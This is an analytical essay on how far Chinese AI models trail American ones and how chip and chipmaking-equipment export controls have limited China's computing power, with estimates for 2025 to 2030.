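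The disagreement over how far Chinese models lagged grew in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the leading American models in front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot itself, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind and did better on benchmarks than in practice.

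British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities, 2026). The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

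By autumn, some measures showed a very small gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap doesn't show how hard the remaining tasks are. In CAISI's results, for example, DeepSeek V4 is 3% behind on competition mathematics and more than 40% behind on program rewriting. A Mozilla study found a four-month gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That matches Epoch AI's average for open-weight models since January 2026, though both comparisons exclude Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private.

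Forecasts for 2027 are less favourable to China. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on copying from American models. Forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73% chance that some Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. They treat 160 as the level of Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, so a Chinese model that reached that score in March 2027 would be about nine months behind it.

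All these measures compare released models, and a company may have a better one that it has not released. They also leave out how many users each company can serve. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. They argue that today's gap is a poor guide to how quickly Chinese companies would catch up if American ones slowed down, because they would have less to copy.

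### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. It had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. If a final run uses a fifth of a project's computing power, the whole project would have cost at least $28 million in chip time.

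RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) treats V3 and R1 as evidence of gaps in the controls. The H800 chip met the October 2022 rule without losing any processing speed, and DeepSeek bought it before Washington tightened that rule. V3 was a success for the company's engineers, but it doesn't show how they would have done under an effective rule.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has repeatedly said that access to chips is his greatest difficulty. In a 2024 interview that Miller quotes in AI Frontiers, he denied that money was a problem and said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek didn't hold its first funding round with institutional investors until July 2026, which supports his claim. His decision to seek outside money then suggests that capital has since become a constraint too.

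Huawei's Ascend chips were the obvious substitute for Nvidia's. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by the Chinese authorities, had tried to train R1's successor on Ascends but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends only to run the trained model, and the new model was late. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Such faults do the most harm in training, where one failed machine can hold up thousands of others.

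DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but neither company has said whether this was pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or post-training, which refines the result. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells.

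Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's paid traffic and much of its post-training, which consists largely of generating trial answers. They find no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends and think it still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs. In June, a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

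The harder test will come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which relays a Chinese newspaper's report. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the plan as a move to full training. If it works, Huawei and DeepSeek will have taken about two years to overcome the 2025 failure.

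Another company may have got there first. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese-designed chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. The usual estimate of training work is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

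Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that 50,000 chips of the Ascend 910B's class could do this in about 33 days, so they find the claim believable. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. If its chips were 910Bs, many probably contained dies that TSMC made. In that case, the run shows more about Huawei's designs and software than about China's fabs.

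### What Horinger can train

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a sense of how much computing power Chinese chips can provide at scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip data. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023, opened the first AI building by June 2025 and had three running by August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth by the end of December, which would raise capacity to 104,000 H100 equivalents.

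Horinger is small by American standards, with 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It is also inefficient. Its capital cost of $6.4 billion and its 170 megawatts of power work out to about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.4 kilowatts for an actual H100.

Horinger could still train a very good model. Suppose its chips work on 16-bit numbers, which halves their speed, and reach 30% of that speed in practice. Suppose also that faults waste a quarter of the time. The site would then perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that pre-training Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so Horinger could do it in just over two weeks. But 100 days at Horinger would provide only a third of the computing that Epoch AI thinks the American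 company xAI used for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

This estimate is generous because it assumes that all three buildings can be used together on one model and that Huawei turns away every other customer. Horinger also runs on Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, which relied heavily on TSMC's dies and foreign memory. Epoch AI does not expect a building with the newer Ascend 950s there until early 2028. As Huawei's supply of foreign parts runs out, the number of such sites will depend on how many chips SMIC and CXMT can supply parts for.

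### Miller's judgement on training and deployment

In July 2025, Miller concluded that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models' quality but may have limited how widely Chinese companies could deploy them. On quality, he cited benchmarks that showed Chinese and American models fairly evenly matched. He warned that the gap could grow within a year or two as American companies built much larger clusters.

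By late 2026 the gap hadn't grown on the broad measures, and it had shrunk on several. The best evidence against Miller's view is that Chinese models do much worse on non-public and hacking tests than their overall rankings suggest. Many of those tests involve long tasks, and companies use large amounts of computing power in post-training to teach models to do them. A shortage of computing power could explain the weakness, but so could inexperience or tuning for public benchmarks.

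The reasoning also has a weakness, because the controls could be slowing China even if the gap stays constant. Suppose Chinese models would trail by two months without controls and trail by seven with them. The gap could stay at seven months year after year while the controls were setting China back by five. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates that Chinese models were two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. If he is right, the controls did not stop China from catching up, but it might have caught up sooner without them.

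In 2025, the evidence on whether the chip shortage slowed deployment was mixed. DeepSeek had to restrict API access to its R1 model, presumably because it lacked chips, and an executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that shortages could slow the adoption of AI. Yet media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies.

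A shortage of computing power can affect users without turning them away. In 2026, DeepSeek could meet demand as long as most customers accepted its smaller model, V4 Flash, instead of the larger V4 Pro. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that its paid services handled 3–10 trillion tokens a day. Its 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11–17 trillion a day if most users chose Flash, but only 3.1–4.8 trillion if everyone used Pro. About 70% of its traffic from AI agents already went to Flash, either because it was cheap or because DeepSeek had priced it to save chips.

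Heavy use of a Chinese model abroad doesn't necessarily show that China has the computing power to run it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, with about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to early October. But DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights, so foreign cloud companies can run them on their own Nvidia chips. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s.

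The gap between Chinese and US AI companies looks larger when measured by revenue than by usage. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices in China are part of the reason. If Chinese companies charge a fifth as much for the same work, a tenth of the revenue means about half as much work. The newsletter eyeonchina argues in *Where Are They Now* that China can design chips capable of running frontier models but cannot make enough of them for the whole economy.

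Miller's view of deployment therefore still looks plausible, though the shortage seems to limit the size of the models that companies can offer widely more than the number of people they can serve. His view of quality holds for public benchmarks but is doubtful for long, difficult tasks.

### Why the gap is so small

One explanation is that Chinese developers use more efficient methods. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, said in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that they had cut the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others, to about a tenth. They also rely on designs that use only a small part of the model for each token, as LongCat does. Kimi K3 activates only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time.

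CAISI's cost figures support this explanation only moderately. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the test. Prices also depend on profit margins, so they are an imperfect measure of efficiency.

A second explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies also said it had reduced the companies' research and computing costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

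The most specific public numbers come from Anthropic. According to Just Security, it reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, which leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models are better known. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, all 16 million come to 80 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Meituan used to train LongCat.

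Distillation on that scale can't replace pre-training, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where a small number of well-reasoned examples can change how a model works. It also means the Chinese company needs to run fewer experiments, because the American company has already found out which kinds of training produce a good answer. So distillation can make up for a shortage of computing power for research more easily than for a shortage of chips to serve users.

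The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady gap points to distillation, since each new American model gives Chinese companies something to copy within months. But any company that follows a leader closely will show a steady lag, whether it copies outputs, reads published research or hires people who know the methods. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in stricter rules, attributes the small gap to both distillation and loopholes in the chip controls.

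Open publication is a third explanation. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, in the newsletter aiproem, reports that people in the industry think DeepSeek supplies a near-frontier base model and other Chinese companies close the rest of the gap through post-training. One expensive training run can then serve many companies, so China gets more out of its computing power. This can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba, Moonshot and Meituan train their own base models, but they can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes.

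Finally, Chinese developers had more computing power than the rules were meant to allow. At the start of 2026, about two-thirds of the computing power available to them came from foreign-designed chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats smuggling, remote access to foreign chips and distillation as parts of a single response to the controls.

The next year may help to separate these explanations. If distillation matters most, blocking it should widen the gap within one or two model generations, mainly in post-trained skills. Losing rented chips should take longer to show and should affect the size of new models and the number of experiments. The effects may be hard to tell apart, though, because the US government restricted rentals in November 2026, just as American companies and agencies were acting against distillation.

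### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers efficient

Many critics of the chip controls believe that the shortage produced the efficient methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the rules may be accelerating China's progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers are adapting to hardware limits instead of being held back by them. Burke similarly told Osmonbekov that Chinese companies found an attention method that needs less computing power because they could not simply use more chips.

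Engineers clearly developed some techniques to work around a particular hardware limit. Meituan's chips had less memory than an H800, so its engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways, including a new method for one especially large block of the model. Engineers with better chips would not do this. Such work may be of little use elsewhere, and Meituan's engineers could have spent the time on something else.

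Efficiency has also improved quickly where there were no controls. Epoch AI's data allow a comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

| Model | Training operations | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba, July 2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
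| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |

DeepSeek beat GPT-4 with a sixth of the computing power, but this was not clearly an effect of scarcity, because OpenAI beat GPT-4 by more with less than a quarter of the computing power. Alibaba's model does better than OpenAI's for the same amount of training, which is some evidence of a Chinese advantage. But distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) would produce the same pattern, the plausible ranges of the two scores overlap slightly, and OpenAI may not use its best methods in a model it gives away.

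A convincing test of whether scarcity drives efficiency would compare how fast Chinese and American companies became more efficient before and after the controls, using only models that were not trained on a rival's outputs. Researchers could also compare companies within China. If scarcity does drive efficiency, those with the fewest chips should have improved the most, and ByteDance, which rents large amounts of computing power abroad, should have improved less. Companies rarely publish enough about their failed experiments and training data to make either comparison possible.

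Even if scarcity did make Chinese developers more efficient, the gain would have to make up for the lost chips. The amount of work a company can do is roughly its computing power multiplied by its efficiency. If the controls cut computing power by a third, the top of the range estimated for the start of 2026, scarcity would have to raise efficiency by 50% to offset the loss. American companies can also adopt any method that DeepSeek publishes and run it on many more chips.

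## Estimating the two effects together

Rough estimates suggest that chip controls have so far deprived China of more computing power than equipment controls have, assuming Chinese firms would otherwise have kept buying more than a fifth of Nvidia's chips. By 2030, equipment controls could account for a third or more of the loss.

### Four cases

The effect of each control depends on whether the other is in place, so an estimate needs four cases: neither control, chip controls only, equipment controls only, and both. The following example uses invented numbers for the computing power China adds in a year, in millions of H100 equivalents (H100e).

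| | No chip controls | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| No equipment controls | 10 | 6 |
| Equipment controls | 9 | 2 |

If China can import chips freely, equipment controls reduce its computing power by only 1 million H100e (from 10 million to 9 million), because buyers replace most of the missing Chinese chips with foreign ones. Under chip controls, buyers can't do this, so the same equipment controls reduce computing power by 4 million (from 6 million to 2 million). Chip controls reduce it by 4 million if Chinese fabs can buy the tools to make replacements (from 10 million to 6 million), but by 7 million if they can't (from 9 million to 2 million).

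The larger figures show what China would regain if a government with both controls dropped one, and the smaller figures show what China would lose if a government with neither introduced one. China loses 8 million in total under both controls. The two smaller figures add up to only 5 million because China loses the other 3 million only when both controls are in force. The two larger figures add up to 11 million because each includes that 3 million.

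The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result like this. It averages what each part contributes over every order in which the parts could have arrived, and with two controls there are only two orders. If N, C, E and B stand for China's supply with neither control, chip controls only, equipment controls only and both, then:

Loss due to equipment controls = ½ × [(N − E) + (C − B)] = ½ × (1 + 4) = 2.5 million

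Loss due to chip controls = ½ × [(N − C) + (E − B)] = ½ × (4 + 7) = 5.5 million

The two losses add up to the full 8 million, but the Shapley split is only one way to share credit between the controls. Another is to credit them in the order that governments introduced them. If equipment controls came first, as the EUV denial did in 2019, they would be credited with 1 million and chip controls with 7 million. In the reverse order, each would be credited with 4 million.

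Ranking the controls by their effects is easier than measuring each effect. Subtracting the first formula from the second leaves E − C, which is 9 million − 6 million, or 3 million. Chip controls therefore have the larger effect whenever China would have more computing power with free access to foreign chips than with free access to foreign tools. The other two cases change the size of the effects but not which is larger.

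### How long each control takes to work

Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips for this reason.

Suppose one control stops a single shipment of 1 million H100e, and another keeps out tools that would have made 200,000 H100e a year. If chips last five years, the lost shipment lowers China's stock by 1 million at once, and the effect is gone after five years. The missing tools lower the stock by 200,000 after one year, 400,000 after two and 1 million after five. The stock then stays 1 million lower for as long as the tools would have kept running.

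Chip controls also affect AI models sooner than equipment controls do. Buying and installing chips takes perhaps 6–12 months, and developing a model on them takes another 6–18, so a chip control starts to affect new models after roughly one to two years. It can affect service to users even earlier. A new equipment control must first leave a fab short of machines, then developers short of chips, so it may take about five years to affect models.

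The record roughly fits these delays. The lack of EUV machines was clearly holding SMIC back by about 2023, four years after the denial. The HBM control of December 2024 took less time to have an effect, because Huawei's stockpile lasted only into 2026.

If AI transforms the world by 2030, a new ban on machine sales may come too late to be relied on alone. But the controls of 2019 and 2022 should have much of their effect before then, and a ban on servicing would affect machines already in use. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that 350 advanced lithography machines are running in China, and SemiAnalysis once estimated that a complete loss of sales and service could cripple Chinese fabs within six months.

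### Two paths for Chinese production

Before the controls, China already planned to make its own chips and chipmaking tools, so a fair comparison has to include those plans both with and without equipment controls. Many people leave the plans out of one scenario, either by counting every Chinese tool installed since 2022 as a response to the controls or by assuming that without the controls China would have bought foreign tools forever.

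Suppose chip controls are in force throughout. Without equipment controls, Chinese fabs buy foreign tools and make 5 million H100e a year. With equipment controls, they make 2 million a year until Chinese tools are good enough to replace the foreign ones, then 5 million. Under the earlier plans, Chinese tools would be good enough after ten years. If the controls don't change that date, China loses 3 million H100e a year for ten years, or 30 million in total.

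| When Chinese tools are good enough | H100e that China loses in total |
|---|---|
| After 5 years, because controls sped up toolmaking | 15 million |
| After 10 years, as under the earlier plans | 30 million |
| After 15 years, because controls slowed toolmaking | 45 million |

A five-year speed-up therefore recovers half of the original loss of 30 million. If losing foreign components and experts slowed toolmaking instead, the loss would be 50% larger than the original.

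The controls would backfire completely only if Chinese tools arrived early and were also better or cheaper than the foreign ones. Suppose Chinese tools let fabs make 8 million H100e a year, and arrive after five years with the controls or ten years without them. In years six to ten, China then makes 3 million more a year with the controls than without them, which exactly makes up for its losses in the first five. After year ten, the two paths are the same. China would therefore make more chips overall only if its own tools raised output more than 60% above what foreign tools allowed, and it would still have been short of chips for the first five years.

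The same reasoning applies to EUV. If a Chinese EUV machine is ready for production in 2035 instead of 2030, China will have gone without one for 16 years instead of 11. With a constant yearly loss, the total loss would be about 45% larger, but the yearly loss would probably grow because TSMC's processes keep improving.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2030

The next table applies the four cases to real data, with figures in millions of H100e. The first row shows China's total computing power at the end of 2025, including rented chips. The other rows show how much China adds in one year, excluding rented chips. "Equipment controls only" assumes that Chinese buyers kept the 20–25% share of Nvidia's data-centre business that they had before the controls. "Chip controls only" assumes that China could buy any foreign tool, including EUV machines.

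| Period | Both controls | Equipment controls only | Chip controls only | Equipment controls' part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 2.8 | 3.5–4.2 | 3.7 | 40–45% |
| Added in 2026 | 1.6 | 5.7–6.9 | 2.4 | 9–15% |
| Added in 2028 | 1 | 21–26 | 6 | 11–18% |
| Added in 2030, if Chinese production grows fast | 15 | 35–40 | 30 | 33–40% |

The last column uses the Shapley split and the middle of the range for "equipment controls only". The column gives a range because nobody knows how much China would have had with neither control. If buyers with free access to Nvidia's chips had no use for extra Chinese ones, free access to tools would have added nothing. If they had used every chip they could get, free access to tools would have added as much as it would with chip controls in place.

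The HBM control stays in force in every case because it restricts neither finished chips nor machines. All these figures are rough. Those for "chip controls only" are the least certain because they describe fabs that never existed.

### The stock at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk's median estimate of the actual stock is 2.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* supports the part of this estimate that covers chips inside China. Using customs records, it finds that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, close to the 9% that ChinaTalk's figures imply.

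Without chip controls, the stock would have depended mostly on China's share of Nvidia's sales. If that share is s, Nvidia's chips are 95% of those that Chinese firms own, and the firms rent another 1 million H100e abroad, the total in millions of H100e is:

12 × s / 0.95 + 1

Here 12 million H100e is Nvidia's part of the world stock. If China's share of that were 20–25%, its total computing power would be 3.5–4.2 million H100e. At a share of about 14%, the total would equal the actual 2.8 million, so the chip controls reduced China's computing power only if its share would have stayed above about 14% without them.

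The estimate for chip controls without equipment controls is more speculative. It assumes that with access to EUV machines and every other tool, Chinese companies would have supplied twice as many chips of their own design as they actually did, which adds 0.9 million H100e. That is far less than SMIC would have made if it had grown as large as Chris Miller imagines, but it is generous for a company that would have been learning to use EUV while competing with TSMC for machines. China could have bought the memory for these chips freely until December 2024.

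On these assumptions, the two controls had similar effects. If Chinese buyers with free access to Nvidia chips had no use for the extra Chinese chips, the Shapley split attributes a loss of about 600,000 H100e to chip controls and about 450,000 to equipment controls. Chip controls account for the larger loss only if China's share of Nvidia's sales would have stayed above 21%, and its historical range is 20–25%.

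Even a change in the smuggling estimate could remove the difference. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is about 200,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. Because smuggling happens under both "both controls" and "chip controls only", using Epoch AI's figure would raise both totals by that amount. The estimated effects of the two controls would then be equal.

The result changes most if "equipment controls" means only the rules from 2022 on, as some people use the term. That definition excludes the earlier denial of EUV, so SMIC lacks EUV in all four cases. Suppose SMIC made dies for 300,000 H100e of the Chinese-designed chips, and access to other tools would have raised its yields enough to make 50% more, giving China another 150,000 H100e. Under the Shapley split, equipment controls would then account for about 75,000 H100e of the loss and chip controls for about 1 million.

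### 2026

China's supply in 2026 comes from three sources. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips totaling 880,000 H100e, and if Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, China makes 1.1 million. Licensed H200s add nearly 100,000. The suspicious server trade of $11 billion, at about $400,000 for a server with eight chips, comes to 220,000 chips. These would total 220,000 H100e if they were all H200s and 550,000 if they were all B200s, so 400,000 is a reasonable middle figure. The three sources add up to 1.6 million H100e.

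If China had received 20–25% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100e without chip controls, it would have had 4.6–5.8 million H100e on top of its own production. The estimate adds Chinese chips to these imports because AI chips are scarce and Huawei can sell what it makes. This makes chip controls look somewhat more important, because some customers would have switched to Nvidia chips for better value. On Epoch AI's price assumptions, Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. But even if imports had replaced every Chinese chip, the total would have been far above 1.6 million.

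The estimate for chip controls is also too high because Chinese firms rent computing power abroad. Every million H100e of new capacity they rented there in 2026 reduces the loss from chip controls by up to a million H100e.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), provides a partial check. It examines the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of the B300 at half the price. IFP estimates that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all exports and nobody smuggled chips, but less than four times as much if Washington approved the B30A.

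If total supply stays the same, those ratios mean China's share rises more than sixfold, from one part in 32 to more than one in five. The estimate here rises fourfold, from 1.6 million to about 6.3 million. Most of the difference between the two increases comes from smuggled and licensed chips. Leaving those out lowers the starting point to 1.1 million and makes the increase nearly sixfold.

Equipment controls have a smaller effect in 2026 because China is short of memory, not Ascend dies. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC could already make tens of millions of those dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity. EUV would still have helped, because denser dies do more arithmetic with the same memory. Suppose free access to tools had doubled both the computing power of each SMIC-made Ascend 950 and CXMT's output of HBM. Those chips would provide about 1.3 million H100e instead of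 540,000, and China's total supply would be 2.4 million. If China were still denied EUV, the extra HBM alone would add only about 120,000 H100e.

### 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, and Huawei to produce about 1 million if it uses only Chinese memory. If China still received its old share of Nvidia's output, it would get 20–25 million. The figures for these two years include only Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, which slightly understates Chinese production.

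The estimate for free access to tools assumes that CXMT would make three times as much usable HBM and that SMIC would double the computing power of each chip, raising Huawei's output to 6 million H100e. CXMT would roughly triple its usable HBM if it raised its current yield to SK Hynix's level, but Epoch AI's forecast already includes some improvement by 2028. The estimate therefore probably overstates the effect of equipment controls, yet the effect of chip controls is still much larger.

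Measuring memory speed instead of arithmetic makes Huawei look stronger but doesn't change the ranking. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using Chinese memory to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12–18 million H100 equivalents despite both controls. Doubling the density of its dies would raise the midpoint to 30 million. If Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level and Chinese buyers get their old share of it, free access to chips would give China 35–40 million. The gap between the last two estimates is small because Chinese fabs would by then have enough memory to use better logic dies. It would be wider if Nvidia's output kept growing after 2028, which is likely.

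The 2030 ranking also depends on Chinese chips selling alongside Nvidia's. If Chinese customers had always been able to buy from Nvidia, Huawei might have had fewer buyers and SMIC less reason to expand. If Nvidia's chips replaced Huawei's completely, China would have only 20–25 million H100e without chip controls, and equipment controls would matter more.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

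The following table shows which kind of control costs China more computing power when one assumption changes.

| Changed assumption | End of 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chip, narrowly | Chip | Chip | Chip, narrowly |
| China's share of Nvidia's output would have halved | Equipment | Chip | Chip | Equipment |
| The EUV denial doesn't count | Chip | Chip | Chip | Chip |
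| Beijing would restrict imports anyway | Chip, narrowly | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |
| The HBM control counts as an equipment control | Chip, narrowly | Chip | About equal | Unclear |

The two controls have equal effects when the share of Nvidia's output is about 21% for the end of 2025, 6% for 2026, 5% for 2028 and 15% for 2030. A halved share of 10–12.5% would therefore change the ranking only for 2025 and 2030.

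The import limits make the largest difference. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company is allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported, via AsiaOne, that several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 by November, while around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval. Even if Beijing had admitted all 600,000, China's supply in 2026 would have been about 2.2 million H100e, slightly less than the 2.4 million it might have had with free access to chipmaking tools.

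Whether to hold Beijing's limits fixed depends on the comparison. When estimating the effect of lifting the US chip controls tomorrow, it makes sense to assume that the limits would stay, at least at first. That assumption doesn't suit a comparison with a world in which Washington had never restricted chips, because the limits are partly a response to American policy. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a Chinese debate in which many fear relying on H200s because Washington could cut off the supply at will. Chinese planners wanted domestic chips long before 2018, but they let Nvidia dominate the market until the controls came. In the historical comparison, most of the loss from Beijing's refusal to admit H200s should therefore probably count as an effect of the chip controls.

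The memory shortage changes the ranking less directly. If the HBM control counts as an equipment control, removing equipment controls would also let Huawei buy foreign memory. At Patel and colleagues' upper limit, 5 million Ascend 910Cs would provide about 4 million H100e, and smuggled and licensed chips would bring China's supply in 2026 to 4.5 million. That is below the 5.7–6.9 million it would have without chip controls. But if China received half its old share of Nvidia's output, it would get only 3.4–4 million without chip controls, which would mean that equipment controls reduce its supply more.

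Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei would produce about 11 million H100e in 2028 if it could legally buy ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply to it that year. Denser dies might double that to 22 million, about what China could get from Nvidia. The HBM control may therefore matter as much in 2028 as all the restrictions on machines.

### ITIF's preference for equipment controls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls the Biden administration's chip controls largely a failure but praises the equipment controls that the administration agreed with Japan and the Netherlands. The foundation, a Washington think tank, writes of the equipment controls that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It argues that blocking Nvidia's sales to China gives Chinese chipmakers a reason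 to improve and a market to sell to, while Nvidia loses revenue it needs for research.

ITIF is right that the tool industry is a good place for controls. The United States, Europe and Japan add 89% of the value in chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and an EUV machine is hard to smuggle and install. But if Washington wants to limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use, selling them chips defeats much of the purpose of the tool controls. ITIF's policy is close to the "equipment controls only" case. In that case, if China had kept its old share of Nvidia's sales, it would have had 3.5–4.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead of 2.8 million.

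ITIF might reply that China's dependence on American chips is valuable in itself, because Huawei would earn less and Washington could still cut China off in a crisis. This is the best argument for ITIF's policy, but Chinese officials understand it too, and that is one reason they hold back H200 imports. The argument also implies letting China have more computing power now in exchange for China making less of its own later. In the optimistic case for 2030, where Chinese chips become plentiful, that trade looks better for Washington than it does in 2026.

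Some of ITIF's evidence looks weaker now. ITIF presents the Ascend 910B and 910C as proof of how quickly Huawei moved production to mainland China, but many of those chips contained dies from TSMC. They are better evidence of weak enforcement of the chip controls than of rapid progress by Chinese fabs. ITIF also describes the H20 as comparable to the H100. The two are comparable in memory, but the H20 does arithmetic only 15% as fast.

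It is also unclear whether equipment controls cost allied companies less than chip controls do. ITIF cites a $5.5 billion loss to Nvidia from the H20 restriction, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the proposed new rules put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Nvidia, whose suppliers have been short of capacity, has been able to sell most of its other chips elsewhere.

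### Whether either control matters in the long run

American Action Forum compares today's controls with those the United States and its allies placed on the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it permanently. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that even some leading supporters of the controls accept that China will eventually be able to develop frontier models. It also warns that American chip controls will stop working as intended if China builds its own advanced chip industry.

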